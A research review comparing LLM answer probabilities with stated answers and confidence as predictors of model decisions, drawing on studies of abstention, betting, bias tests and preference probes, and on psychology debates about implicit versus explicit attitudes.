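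Small samples of models can give misleading correlations. In Andric's pilot study of eight models, associations correlated with behavior at −0.63, but the sign reversed in the full study. Across 25 models, Contreras found a correlation of 0.26 between self-reported verbosity and the number of disclaimers in the models' replies, with a 95 percent interval from −0.41 to 0.61.

The comparison has to run across questions within a model, because it is easy to write 475 questions but no researcher has that many models that differ enough to count as separate cases.

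Andric's association test also has little to do with answer probabilities, because it counts the words models write instead of using their logits. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 out of 1, which leaves little room for differences between models. The word list includes "selfish", "self-centered" and "selfless", so a model could score high just by knowing what the words mean. Andric acknowledges that the test measures explicit associations between words, not unconscious attitudes.

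The choices have a similar problem because Andric ran everything at temperature 0.1. At that setting, a model that favors an option 60 to 40 picks it 98 percent of the time, so the behavior score barely distinguishes weak leanings from strong ones.

### Word associations and embeddings

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two indirect measures, neither of which involves logits, on the same decisions. One was their word-association test, in which a model writes a name after each word on a list. The other used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings.

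In the decision task, GPT-4 might invent profiles of Julia and Ben, then suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. A one-point increase in association bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If those odds were even at a bias of 0, a model with a bias of 1 would make the stereotyped decision 73 percent of the time. Embedding bias also predicted the decisions, but less strongly.

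The design favored the association test. The researchers had GPT-4 do the association test and the decision task in a single prompt to pair each decision with its own association score. The words GPT-4 had just assigned to Julia were therefore in its context when it chose her workshop. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire in the same conversation can change what a model does. The association test could have changed GPT-4's decisions in the same way, an advantage that embedding scores can't have.

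The embeddings also came from separate OpenAI models, since GPT-4's own weren't available. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by testing Llama3-Chat-8B, whose internal representations they could read, and written associations again predicted decisions better. They also note that the decision task closely mirrors the association test. The study provides good evidence that written associations can predict similar choices in the same prompt, but little evidence about answer probabilities.

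### Confidence, bets and corrections

Confidence is easier to test than preference because it should affect particular actions. A model that is unsure of an answer should be more likely to look it up, change it or decline to give it. Researchers can calculate confidence from the logits, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and then see which better predicts those actions.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, did read logits. They measured the confidence of seven models in up to three ways:

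- For logit confidence, they asked whether a statement was true or false and divided the probability of "T" by the total for "T" and "F".
- For verbal confidence, the model wrote a probability between 0 and 1.
- For sampling confidence, the model answered the question 100 times, and they counted how often it agreed with its usual answer.

In the first experiment, models bet on real forecasting questions at given market prices. They bet on the side their confidence favored at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. This held for both logit and verbal confidence. Most models had passed a simpler version with a coin toss, so they understood the task.

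The logit measure doesn't give the number a bettor needs. The prompt asks for "T" if the model thinks an event will happen. A model that puts the chance at 60 percent should say "T" every time, so the probability of "T" could reasonably be 0.95. If the market price is 0.70, that model should bet against the event. With the logarithmic utility used in some of the tests, its best bet is about 14 percent of its money on "no". If 0.95 were taken as its estimate, the best bet would be 83 percent on "yes", and the model's sensible bet on "no" would count as inconsistent. Verbal confidence avoids this problem, but the betting prompt let models reason and showed them the market price, either of which could have changed the estimate.

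In the second experiment, models could answer a trivia question or use a search tool. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and answering without a search. Most correlations were positive but moderate, while those for Mistral with verbal confidence and Llama with logits were close to zero.

In the third experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. This gives the fairest comparison because the researchers used both sampling and logit confidence to predict the same responses from the three open models. The table shows the rank correlations between confidence and keeping the answer, again from ten groups of questions.

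| Questions | Llama, sampling | Llama, logits | Gemma, sampling | Gemma, logits | Mistral, sampling | Mistral, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of computer code | 0.90 | −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Short factual questions | 0.64 | −0.89 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.47 |
| School math | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

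Sampling averages 0.61 and logits 0.41, but each method is ahead in six of the twelve comparisons. The difference in the averages comes mostly from a few very poor logit results, particularly for Llama on short factual questions. With only ten groups, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so several of these figures are weak evidence.

The labels "logit" and "sampling" can also mislead, because the two measures are based on different questions. In this experiment, the logit figure comes from asking the model whether its earlier answer was true. The sampling figure estimates how often the model would give that answer, averaged over the different ways it might reason, so it is closer to the model's overall probability of giving the answer. Part of any advantage one measure has over the other may therefore come from the question asked rather than from how confidence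 was measured.

The paper also gives overall consistency scores of 0.61 for sampling, 0.47 for logits and 0.36 for verbal confidence. These scores aren't comparable, because the sampling figure comes only from the third experiment, the verbal figure only from the first two, and the logit figure from all three.

### Two kinds of confidence and the same abstentions

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a fair test. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and read the probability of the option that the model chose. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Later they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, not answering.

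The models abstained on between 27 and 82 percent of the questions. For GPT-4o, the regression with logit confidence alone was

log-odds of abstaining = 2.75 − 4.87 × confidence

so the predicted chance of abstaining falls from 69 percent at a confidence of 0.4 to 24 percent at 0.8. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty of the question or the information available about it on Wikipedia.

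When Kumaran and colleagues used both kinds of confidence in one regression, each improved on the prediction from the other alone in all four models. Stated confidence helped predict what the models did even though it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so each could add information the other lacked.

The result supports using both measures, but it doesn't prove that the two reflect different things. Combining two noisy measures of the same confidence would also improve prediction. GPT-4o's confidence changed when the researchers shuffled the options, which is a source of such noise.

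The two measures also come from different questions, because the model first gives an answer and is then asked to judge it. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of how the response is measured, a researcher could also read the probabilities of the ten confidence levels and use them to compute a weighted average level. If that average predicted abstention no better than the written level, the contribution of stated confidence would come from asking the second question.

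*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed a model's internal activity at the position where it produces its answer probabilities. This did not affect the confidence the model later stated, so stated confidence is probably not just a report of those probabilities.

How well the logits predict abstention also depends on how researchers transform them. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's logits by 4.1, a value chosen on separate questions to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. The adjusted probabilities explained 15.3 percent of the variation in abstention, compared with 6.3 percent for the raw probabilities. The raw probabilities cluster near 1, and dividing the logits spreads them out. With two options, for example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 become 0.75 and 0.90. A regression on the raw probabilities would therefore make the logits look much less predictive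 than they are.

How well confidence predicts abstention also depends on when the confidence is read. In a further experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a given level of confidence. Abstention correlated at −0.69 with confidence read earlier and at −0.91 with confidence read in the abstention prompt itself. The later reading correlates more strongly because the model's decision comes from the same probabilities. Since the later reading is close to an observation of the action, only the earlier one belongs in a test of prediction.

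Finally, the researchers tried to show that confidence affects whether the model abstains. They altered Gemma 3's internal activity along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions, and abstention fell from 66.5 percent at one extreme to 7.0 percent at the other. But they defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's best option and abstaining. The direction may therefore reflect a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, so the causal claim is less secure than the prediction result.

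### When models don't follow their stated confidence

The remaining studies compare what models state with what they do, but don't measure logits. They can show where stated confidence fails to predict a model's actions, but not whether answer probabilities would predict them better.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if the expected score is at least zero:

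c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost everything. The table shows results for four of the ten models on a very difficult exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. "Distance", calculated from the paper's figures, is how far the stated confidence was from the threshold when the model broke the rule.

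| Model | Stated confidence | Decisions that followed the rule | Distance when they didn't | Score | Score if the rule had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 15% | 0.07 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 40% | 0.14 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 12% | 0.20 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | 0.46 | −0.69 | −0.004 |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano broke the rule about equally often. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence was typically just below the threshold, so a small adjustment to its scale would remove much of the conflict. GPT-5-nano, however, answered even though its stated confidence was about 50%.

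Much of the improvement in the last column could come from answering fewer questions, since a model that always abstained would get 0 and beat every score there. The improved scores alone therefore don't support the paper's view that stated confidence is useful.

A model that breaks the rule can still be predictable. If it answers every question, a forecaster can predict that perfectly without knowing its confidence. But if a model declines almost no questions, no measure can explain which ones it declines. Kumaran and colleagues had to drop Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis for this reason, because it abstained only 4 percent of the time. They warned the other models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, which may be why those models abstained much more often than the models facing numerical penalties.

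### What a stated probability leaves out

A less demanding test is whether a model's stated probability contains all the relevant information behind its decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

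Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability that each of 100 patients has a condition, then diagnoses it in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the patients, the condition should be equally common in both groups. If 20 patients in one group have it and only 10 in the other, the diagnoses reflect information missing from the stated probability.

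All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities lacked, the researchers predicted patients' true conditions first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore contained most, but not all, of the relevant information.

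Here too, noise could explain part of the result. The stated probability and the decision came from separate conversations, and a model may reason differently in each. A second stated probability might then improve the prediction as much as the decision did. Comparing the two improvements would show how much of the information missing from the first stated probability is specific to the decision.

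Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. The evidence was weaker in 6, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever, the pattern was in the wrong direction.

Models seem to be worse at stating their goals. In a second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the same group used the models' decisions to estimate how they weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms and deferrals, and also asked the models to state these weights. The estimated weights described the decisions substantially better than the stated ones. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers fitted the estimates to decisions of the same kind. But all the models had trouble describing their trade-offs, so a model may give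 a useful probability of disease and still misdescribe how it acts on that probability.

### One probability in place of fifteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated every answer as a noisy sign of one underlying degree of belief. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. It judged how likely something was in three of them and made a decision in the other 13, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

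They then estimated a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the answers. For a decision between two options, the formula is

log-odds of choosing the first option = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. If α is −2 and β is 2, the model chooses the first option half the time when z is 0.73, and 90 percent of the time when z is 0.89. A model could accept bets only when it is far more confident than the odds require, and this method would still predict its choices well. The method tests whether a model acts consistently, whereas the abstention rule of Wang and colleagues tests whether it acts as an ideal decision-maker would.

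For the most capable models, predictions from z put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. The researchers then replaced the other 15 answers with one stated probability and calculated the share of predictive performance that remained:

share = (accuracy with one probability − 0.5) / (accuracy with all other answers − 0.5)

If all the other answers give an accuracy of 0.90 and one probability gives 0.87, the share after subtracting 0.50 from each is 0.37/0.40, or about 93 percent. In the best models the share was over 90 percent, so asking once was nearly as good as asking fifteen times. In weak models the share was far lower, and even the belief estimated from all the answers predicted decisions less well.

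This is the strongest evidence for stated probabilities in any of these studies, and it includes recent models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Pal and colleagues found much more inconsistency, possibly because they tested older models and compared the models' bets with an ideal rule.

But the questions and decisions matched very closely. Twelve of the 13 decisions specified a probability threshold, a bet or how much worse one error was than the other, and all 13 concerned the same event as the stated probability. The cases also differed in ways any competent model would notice. For example, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old. So another model's stated probabilities might predict many of the same decisions. The 90 percent figure doesn't show that a model's answer to one question would predict its preference between charities or the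 effort it puts into a task.

The weaker models also showed framing effects. When Smolin and Wilder described equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, a pair of costs or a bet, these models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet. Their stated probabilities could still help rank the cases, but a researcher would have to learn the threshold for each type of prompt. The strongest model tested this way mostly acted on the thresholds the prompts implied.

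A last experiment tested how much the belief depends on the reasoning in a particular conversation. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area. They continued each piece five times and asked for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

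A researcher with a fixed number of questions therefore gets a more precise estimate by having the model reason anew before each answer. If half the variance comes from the reasoning and half from the final answer, averaging five answers that follow the same reasoning leaves 60 percent of the variance of a single answer, while averaging five that each follow new reasoning leaves 20 percent. Averaging over new reasoning also reduces the variance of answer probabilities read after reasoning.

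The reasoning also affected decisions. Answers generally predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces. If a model reasons before it acts, asking it about a case in a separate conversation can reveal what it usually believes, but will miss what it concludes when it reasons before a particular action.

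## Whether a gap reveals two preferences, one or none

When a model's answer probabilities favor one charity and its stated answer names another, the model doesn't necessarily prefer the first and name the second out of politeness. Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar gap between people's scores on implicit and explicit tests of their attitudes. Someone's scores may differ because the person has two attitudes, because they edit a single attitude before reporting it, or because both tests measure one attitude badly. Psychologists haven't settled the dispute, but they have worked out which results would distinguish these explanations, and researchers can look for the same results in language models.

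### The argument for a hidden preference

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Answer probabilities lie closer than stated answers to whatever produces a model's actions.
2. Post-training shapes what a model says but leaves its underlying preferences in place.
3. So where the two measures differ, the probabilities show the real preference.

Premise 1 is true within a single reply, because the model draws the reply from its probabilities. But an action in another conversation comes from different probabilities, computed from a different prompt. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 in a preference question, it doesn't use that number when it advises someone the next day. That probability and the advice are related only because the same weights produce both, and those weights also produce the stated answers. Gawronski and colleagues similarly treat a person's response on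 an implicit measure as a behavior, which may share a cause with other behaviors without causing them. On this view, it isn't surprising that changing people's implicit scores can leave their conduct unchanged.

A clear signal inside the network can also fail to predict what the model does. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to detect them. In four small models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning, the probes detected the errors with an AUC above 0.98. When the researchers used the same probes to predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Probes trained to predict wrong final answers might have done better, because these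 probes had learned only to detect errors, and every problem in the second comparison contained one.

Premise 2 has a more basic problem, because post-training changes the same weights that produce the probabilities. It also seems to change the internal activity behind choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes that predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B will choose. On topics left out of the probes' training, predictions correlated with the post-trained model's preferences at 0.82 when based on that model's activity, but at only 0.63 when based on the base model's activity. The difference was largest for harmful requests and other subjects that post-training concentrates on. Some difference was likely anyway, because both probes had to predict the post-trained model's choices.

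A weaker version of premise 2 is plausible. Post-training may make an answer rare without removing whatever made the model favor it. An example could be the model that nearly always declines to choose between two charities but still gives one of them more probability than the other.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a gap can also come from different prompts or from reading the probabilities in the wrong place. The conclusion makes more sense as a prediction. If the probabilities show the real preference, they should correctly predict actions that the stated answers mispredict.

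### Four theories of two scores

The closest human counterpart to the hidden-preference argument is the dual-attitude model, which Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed in 2000. In this model, when people change their minds, the old attitude remains as an automatic reaction, and the new attitude overrides it when they have the mental capacity to retrieve the new one. Someone who grew up disliking a group may sincerely like it now and still react with the old dislike when tired or rushed.

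Russell Fazio's theory can explain a gap with only one attitude. Fazio and Olson argue in *The MODE model* that motivation and opportunity determine whether an attitude affects behavior spontaneously or through deliberation. A person who wants to be fair and has time to think can correct an automatic reaction before answering a questionnaire, but has little opportunity to do so in a timed sorting task. The two scores should therefore differ most on subjects where people have a reason to correct themselves.

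Gawronski and Bodenhausen propose that an associative process brings a reaction to mind, and that people use a propositional process to check whether the reaction is consistent with what they believe. Someone who feels uneasy about a group but believes it is wrong to judge people by their group may reject the feeling as a basis for an answer. Gawronski and colleagues say that, in both this theory and Fazio's, the same stored associations underlie the two kinds of measure and people have conscious access to them.

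Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg give more weight to the person's situation. They argue that an implicit score reflects the ideas that a situation brings most easily to mind. One person's score can therefore change from week to week while a city's average stays the same, because the city itself changes slowly.

In an experiment in *Of Two Minds*, participants read about a person's behavior and also saw words flashed too briefly to notice. Their explicit attitudes followed the descriptions, while their implicit attitudes followed the flashed words, even when the two conflicted. Random error wouldn't produce this pattern, but either two stored attitudes or Gawronski and Bodenhausen's two processes would, so even opposite scores don't establish that a person has two attitudes.

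### Whether people know their implicit attitudes

People can often predict their own scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) well once researchers explain it, which is evidence against the view that implicit attitudes are unconscious. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, a meta-analysis of replications, found the same pattern in Canada, the United States and Germany. The predictions seemed to reflect more than knowledge of how people typically score. They also fully explained the relationship between implicit scores and ordinary explicit ratings. Participants were less accurate online than in a laboratory, partly because their predictions stayed closer to their explicit ratings.

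People who correctly predict their implicit scores might be working them out from what they know about racial groups and their own past reactions, without sensing the attitude directly. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, tested this by creating new attitudes during the experiment. In four studies with 4,448 participants, they pushed implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions. People's predictions were either unrelated to their implicit scores or accurate only when their implicit and explicit attitudes agreed. They conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that earlier correct predictions probably came from inference. This is good evidence about new attitudes, but people may have better access to attitudes they have held for years.

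A language model that correctly predicts its own answer probabilities could be relying on general knowledge of how assistants behave. Other models' average behavior can predict a model's actions much better than its own self-description does, so a test of self-knowledge has to show that the model's predictions about itself are more accurate than predictions based on that average. Failing the test wouldn't be evidence of a hidden preference, since the model might have no way to report its probabilities.

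### One attitude, measured badly

Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist behind Replication Index, argues that implicit and explicit tests measure mostly the same attitude. He attributes the low correlations between them to measurement error. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* he gives these correlations from a large dataset:

| Subject | Self-rating and IAT | Self-rating and priming | IAT and priming |
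|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

If people had a separate implicit attitude, the IAT should correlate more strongly with priming, another implicit measure, than with self-ratings. But it correlates more strongly with self-ratings on all three subjects. That comparison is a little unfair to the two-attitude view, because noise in the priming scores would lower their correlation with every other measure. A fairer test is whether priming correlates more strongly with the IAT or with self-ratings. On politics the two correlations are equal, as Schimmack would expect, but on race priming correlates more strongly with the IAT. This could reflect an implicit racial attitude, or just the fact that both tests rely on quick responses.

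Schimmack and Vianello and Bar-Anan fitted different statistical models to the same data and reached opposite conclusions. For past voting, Vianello and Bar-Anan's model gives implicit political attitudes a weight of 0.66 and explicit ones 0.10, while Schimmack's gives them 0.11 and 0.71. The two kinds of attitude correlate at about 0.9 after correction for measurement error, so the data contain little information about how much each contributes to the prediction, and the weights depend largely on the models' assumptions.

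Schimmack also cites the stability of IAT scores as evidence against the view that they mainly reflect situations. More than 3,000 medical students took the race IAT three times over six years. Their scores correlated at 0.37 and 0.40 between consecutive tests, and at 0.40 between the first and last. If attitudes had drifted, the longest interval should have produced the lowest correlation. IAT scores also correlated only slightly more with self-ratings from the same occasion than with those from other years, which suggests that passing moods did little to shift both measures together. Passing influences could still affect the IAT alone, and correlations of 0.40 are low enough that those influences could be large.

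### A joint test, and a dispute about its model

In an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree, Axt, Connor and colleagues gave 2,114 White Americans four indirect measures of racial attitudes, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that could reveal discrimination (*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, 2026; preprint 2025). After correcting for measurement error, they found that self-report explained about 45 percent of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5 percent. They write that the results support both optimistic and pessimistic interpretations.

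The 45 percent figure refers to what the four tasks have in common. What people did in any one task was much harder to predict. Replication Index points out that the race IAT's correlations with the individual tasks were only 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11.

Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* objects to how the collaboration modeled implicit attitudes. The collaboration's model estimates a correlation of 0.41 between implicit and explicit attitudes, which seems low enough for them to be two separate attitudes, but its estimate of the implicit attitude depends almost entirely on two versions of the IAT. The implicit attitude in the model accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in one of the other two measures and less than 1 percent in the other. The model also assumes that the two IATs have nothing in common except the attitude, although participants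 do almost the same sorting task in both. If some people are better at that task, the model counts their skill as part of their implicit attitude.

Schimmack shows that other assumptions give very different results. When he assumes that the standard IAT and one of the other implicit measures are equally valid, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rises to 0.74. A model with a single attitude also fits the data well if it allows similar tests to share some extra variation. But the 95 percent interval around 0.74 runs from 0.56 to 0.92, so even under his assumptions the two attitudes aren't quite identical.

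Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, challenges the additional 2.5 percent. He simulated 1,000 people, each with a single attitude that affected their behavior and two noisy measures of that attitude. Both measures significantly predicted behavior, with weights of 0.19 and 0.10, although neither measured anything the other didn't. The collaboration's correction for random error wouldn't prevent this if its implicit factor still included people's skill at taking IATs.

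Feraco then reanalyzed the real data using a model in which a general attitude underlies both kinds of measure. The part unique to implicit measures had a weight of only 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant. This reanalysis is less convincing than the simulation. Implicit attitudes, explicit attitudes and discrimination give the model six numbers to fit (three variances and three covariances), but the model as printed has eight unknowns. Many different sets of weights would fit equally well, so the 0.09 must depend on a further assumption that the printed code doesn't show.

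Evidence also suggests that implicit scores reflect more than test-taking skill. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* measured White Americans' implicit attitudes toward race and toward hair. Both predicted how far people supported a Black plaintiff who alleged discrimination over her natural hairstyle, and each improved the prediction beyond the other and beyond explicit measures. Skill at sorting words is unlikely to explain that support. However, the implicit scores could have improved the prediction only because the explicit measures were noisy, so participants may have been able to report both attitudes.

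### Four readings of a model's gap

These theories suggest four ways to interpret a gap between a model's answer probabilities and its stated answers:

| Reading | What should happen to the gap | What should predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two preferences | It remains when both measures are precise and the question is the same | Each measure predicts some actions that the other gets wrong |
| One preference and a filter on speech | It appears mainly on subjects where training discourages certain answers | Unfiltered answers predict unfiltered actions, and filtered answers predict filtered ones |
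| One preference and measurement error | It shrinks as researchers average over more samples, wordings and orders | Both measures predict the same actions, and the less noisy one does so better |
| Context-dependent dispositions | It changes with the prompt, whichever way researchers read the answer | The measure whose context is most like that of the action predicts it best |

A person can filter an attitude before putting it into words, but a model that samples its answer directly from its probabilities has no step in between where a filter could act. A filter can therefore separate the two measures only through something the probability measurement leaves out, such as written reasoning before the answer or separate software that blocks some replies. If the reasoning causes the gap, turning it off closes the gap automatically, whether the reasoning was hiding a preference or forming one.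 Telling these apart requires looking at what the model does.

Researchers can also try to vary the filter directly. *Many Labs 5* describes a 2008 experiment by Payne, Burkley and Stokes in which implicit and explicit racial attitudes correlated less strongly when participants were under pressure to respond without bias. A filter would produce this result, but the effect was smaller in a 2015 replication, so the human evidence isn't strong. Researchers could run a similar experiment on models by telling them either to answer freely or to avoid bias. Since the instruction would change the models' probabilities as well as their words, researchers would need to check which condition's results better predict what the models do in a conversation with neither instruction.

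Researchers can test whether measurement error explains the gap by correcting the correlation between the two measures for their unreliability. Suppose answer probabilities and stated answers correlate at 0.60 across many pairs of charities. If their reliabilities across different wordings are 0.80 and 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√0.40, or 0.95, which leaves almost no gap to explain. If the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is only 0.65, so measurement error can't be the full explanation.

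A further test compares the two measures across several actions. If a single preference underlies the answer probabilities, the stated answers and the actions, each measure's correlation with an action is the product of how well the measure reflects the preference and how strongly the preference affects the action. Both measures share the second factor, so the ratio of their correlations should be the same for every action.

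| | Correlation with answer probability | Correlation with stated answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short advice | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Long advice | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Refusals | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In this invented example, one preference could explain both kinds of advice, but it could not also explain the refusals. Either two preferences or a difference in context could explain the full table, so researchers would have to vary the prompts to distinguish between these explanations. They would also have to remove any shared bias, such as one toward the letter "A".

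The adversarial collaboration's data allow a rough version of this test. The affect misattribution procedure, in which people judge an unfamiliar symbol just after seeing a face, correlated with the four tasks at 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12. The race IAT's correlations were relatively high and low on much the same tasks. Given sampling errors of about 0.02, the two sets of correlations are roughly proportional, which fits the idea that one attitude underlies both implicit measures.

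### Do quick answers predict quick actions?

Several theories predict that implicit measures will be better at predicting spontaneous behavior and explicit measures at predicting deliberate behavior. Early studies by Fazio, Dovidio and their colleagues found this pattern, as Brownstein and colleagues recount. Among later meta-analyses, the one on sequential priming supported the theories' prediction, but the largest one on the IAT found that the test predicted controllable and uncontrollable behavior about equally well.

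Gawronski and colleagues think unreliable measures of behavior may explain the disagreement. Researchers often observe a spontaneous behavior, such as a gesture, only once, but combine several observations of deliberate behavior. Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 when the measure and the behavior are of the same kind and 0.20 when they aren't. Suppose also that the reliability of the behavior measures is 0.25 for spontaneous and 0.81 for deliberate behavior. Multiplying each true correlation by the square root of the reliability gives what a researcher would see:

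| | Spontaneous behavior | Deliberate behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit measure | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Explicit measure | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The implicit measure now seems to predict both kinds of behavior equally well, as in the IAT meta-analysis, even though the theory is true in this example. The explanation works only if the difference in reliability is as large as the example assumes, and Gawronski and colleagues give no figures for it.

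Better evidence comes from studies of one behavior under different conditions, such as with and without a distracting second task. Gawronski and colleagues cite a 2008 review in which such studies generally supported the prediction. Machery dismisses similar evidence because the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the same is true of most studies he relies on, which is fair but weakens the evidence on both sides. Axt and colleagues, who registered their plan in advance, found some support for the prediction, since indirect measures predicted discrimination better among people with less ability or motivation to control their responses.

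For a language model, the obvious equivalent of deliberation is written reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models Bai and colleagues' word-association test with and without written reasoning. The test covered 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs for each. A score of 1 means the model paired every word with the stereotyped group, 0 means no overall bias, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype.

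| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Claude, the share of words assigned according to the stereotype fell from about 79 to 59 percent. This comparison is the most informative because the researchers only switched a setting. For GPT, they compared two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

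Noise can't explain such a large drop in Claude's average, and a general switch from association to deliberation doesn't explain it well. Reasoning seems to have worked selectively, on associations that developers train models to avoid. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words like "restore" and "cause", which are fairly neutral in themselves but tend to appear in positive or negative contexts. Without reasoning, the models paired these words with positive and negative terms as expected, and reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Among the social stereotypes, reasoning had the largest effect on race and guilt and almost none on skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses.

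This selectivity is consistent with a filter, but Apsel and Jones point out that reasoning could work in two ways. The model might arrive at a stereotyped answer and then suppress it, or its values might guide the answer from the start. Only the first would be a filter. Apsel and Jones suggest reading the models' reasoning to see where the answers begin to differ, though written reasoning may not show everything that affects an answer.

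The experiment shows that reasoning changes a model's score. It also does not test the main dual-process prediction, which is that each score will better predict actions taken under the same condition, with or without reasoning. Both sets of scores come from written answers, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about logits. A full test would measure a preference with and without reasoning, then observe the same action with and without reasoning, in separate conversations.

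Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes closest to testing this. Answers predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces. The model reasoned in both cases, so the difference can't come from whether it reasoned. It seems to depend on the content of the reasoning, which fits the context reading better than the idea that the model has separate quick and deliberate preferences.

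### One mechanism and many preferences

The most direct way to test the context reading is to examine a model's internal activity when it adopts a different persona, a character with its own likes and dislikes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to give each of 6,000 tasks a preference score. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's internal activity as it read a task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87.

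The researchers trained the probe only on the default assistant, with no persona in the prompt. They then told the model to play an evil character, whose preference scores correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at 0.24, whereas a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have scored about −0.15. The probe also predicted every other persona's preferences better than the assistant's own scores did.

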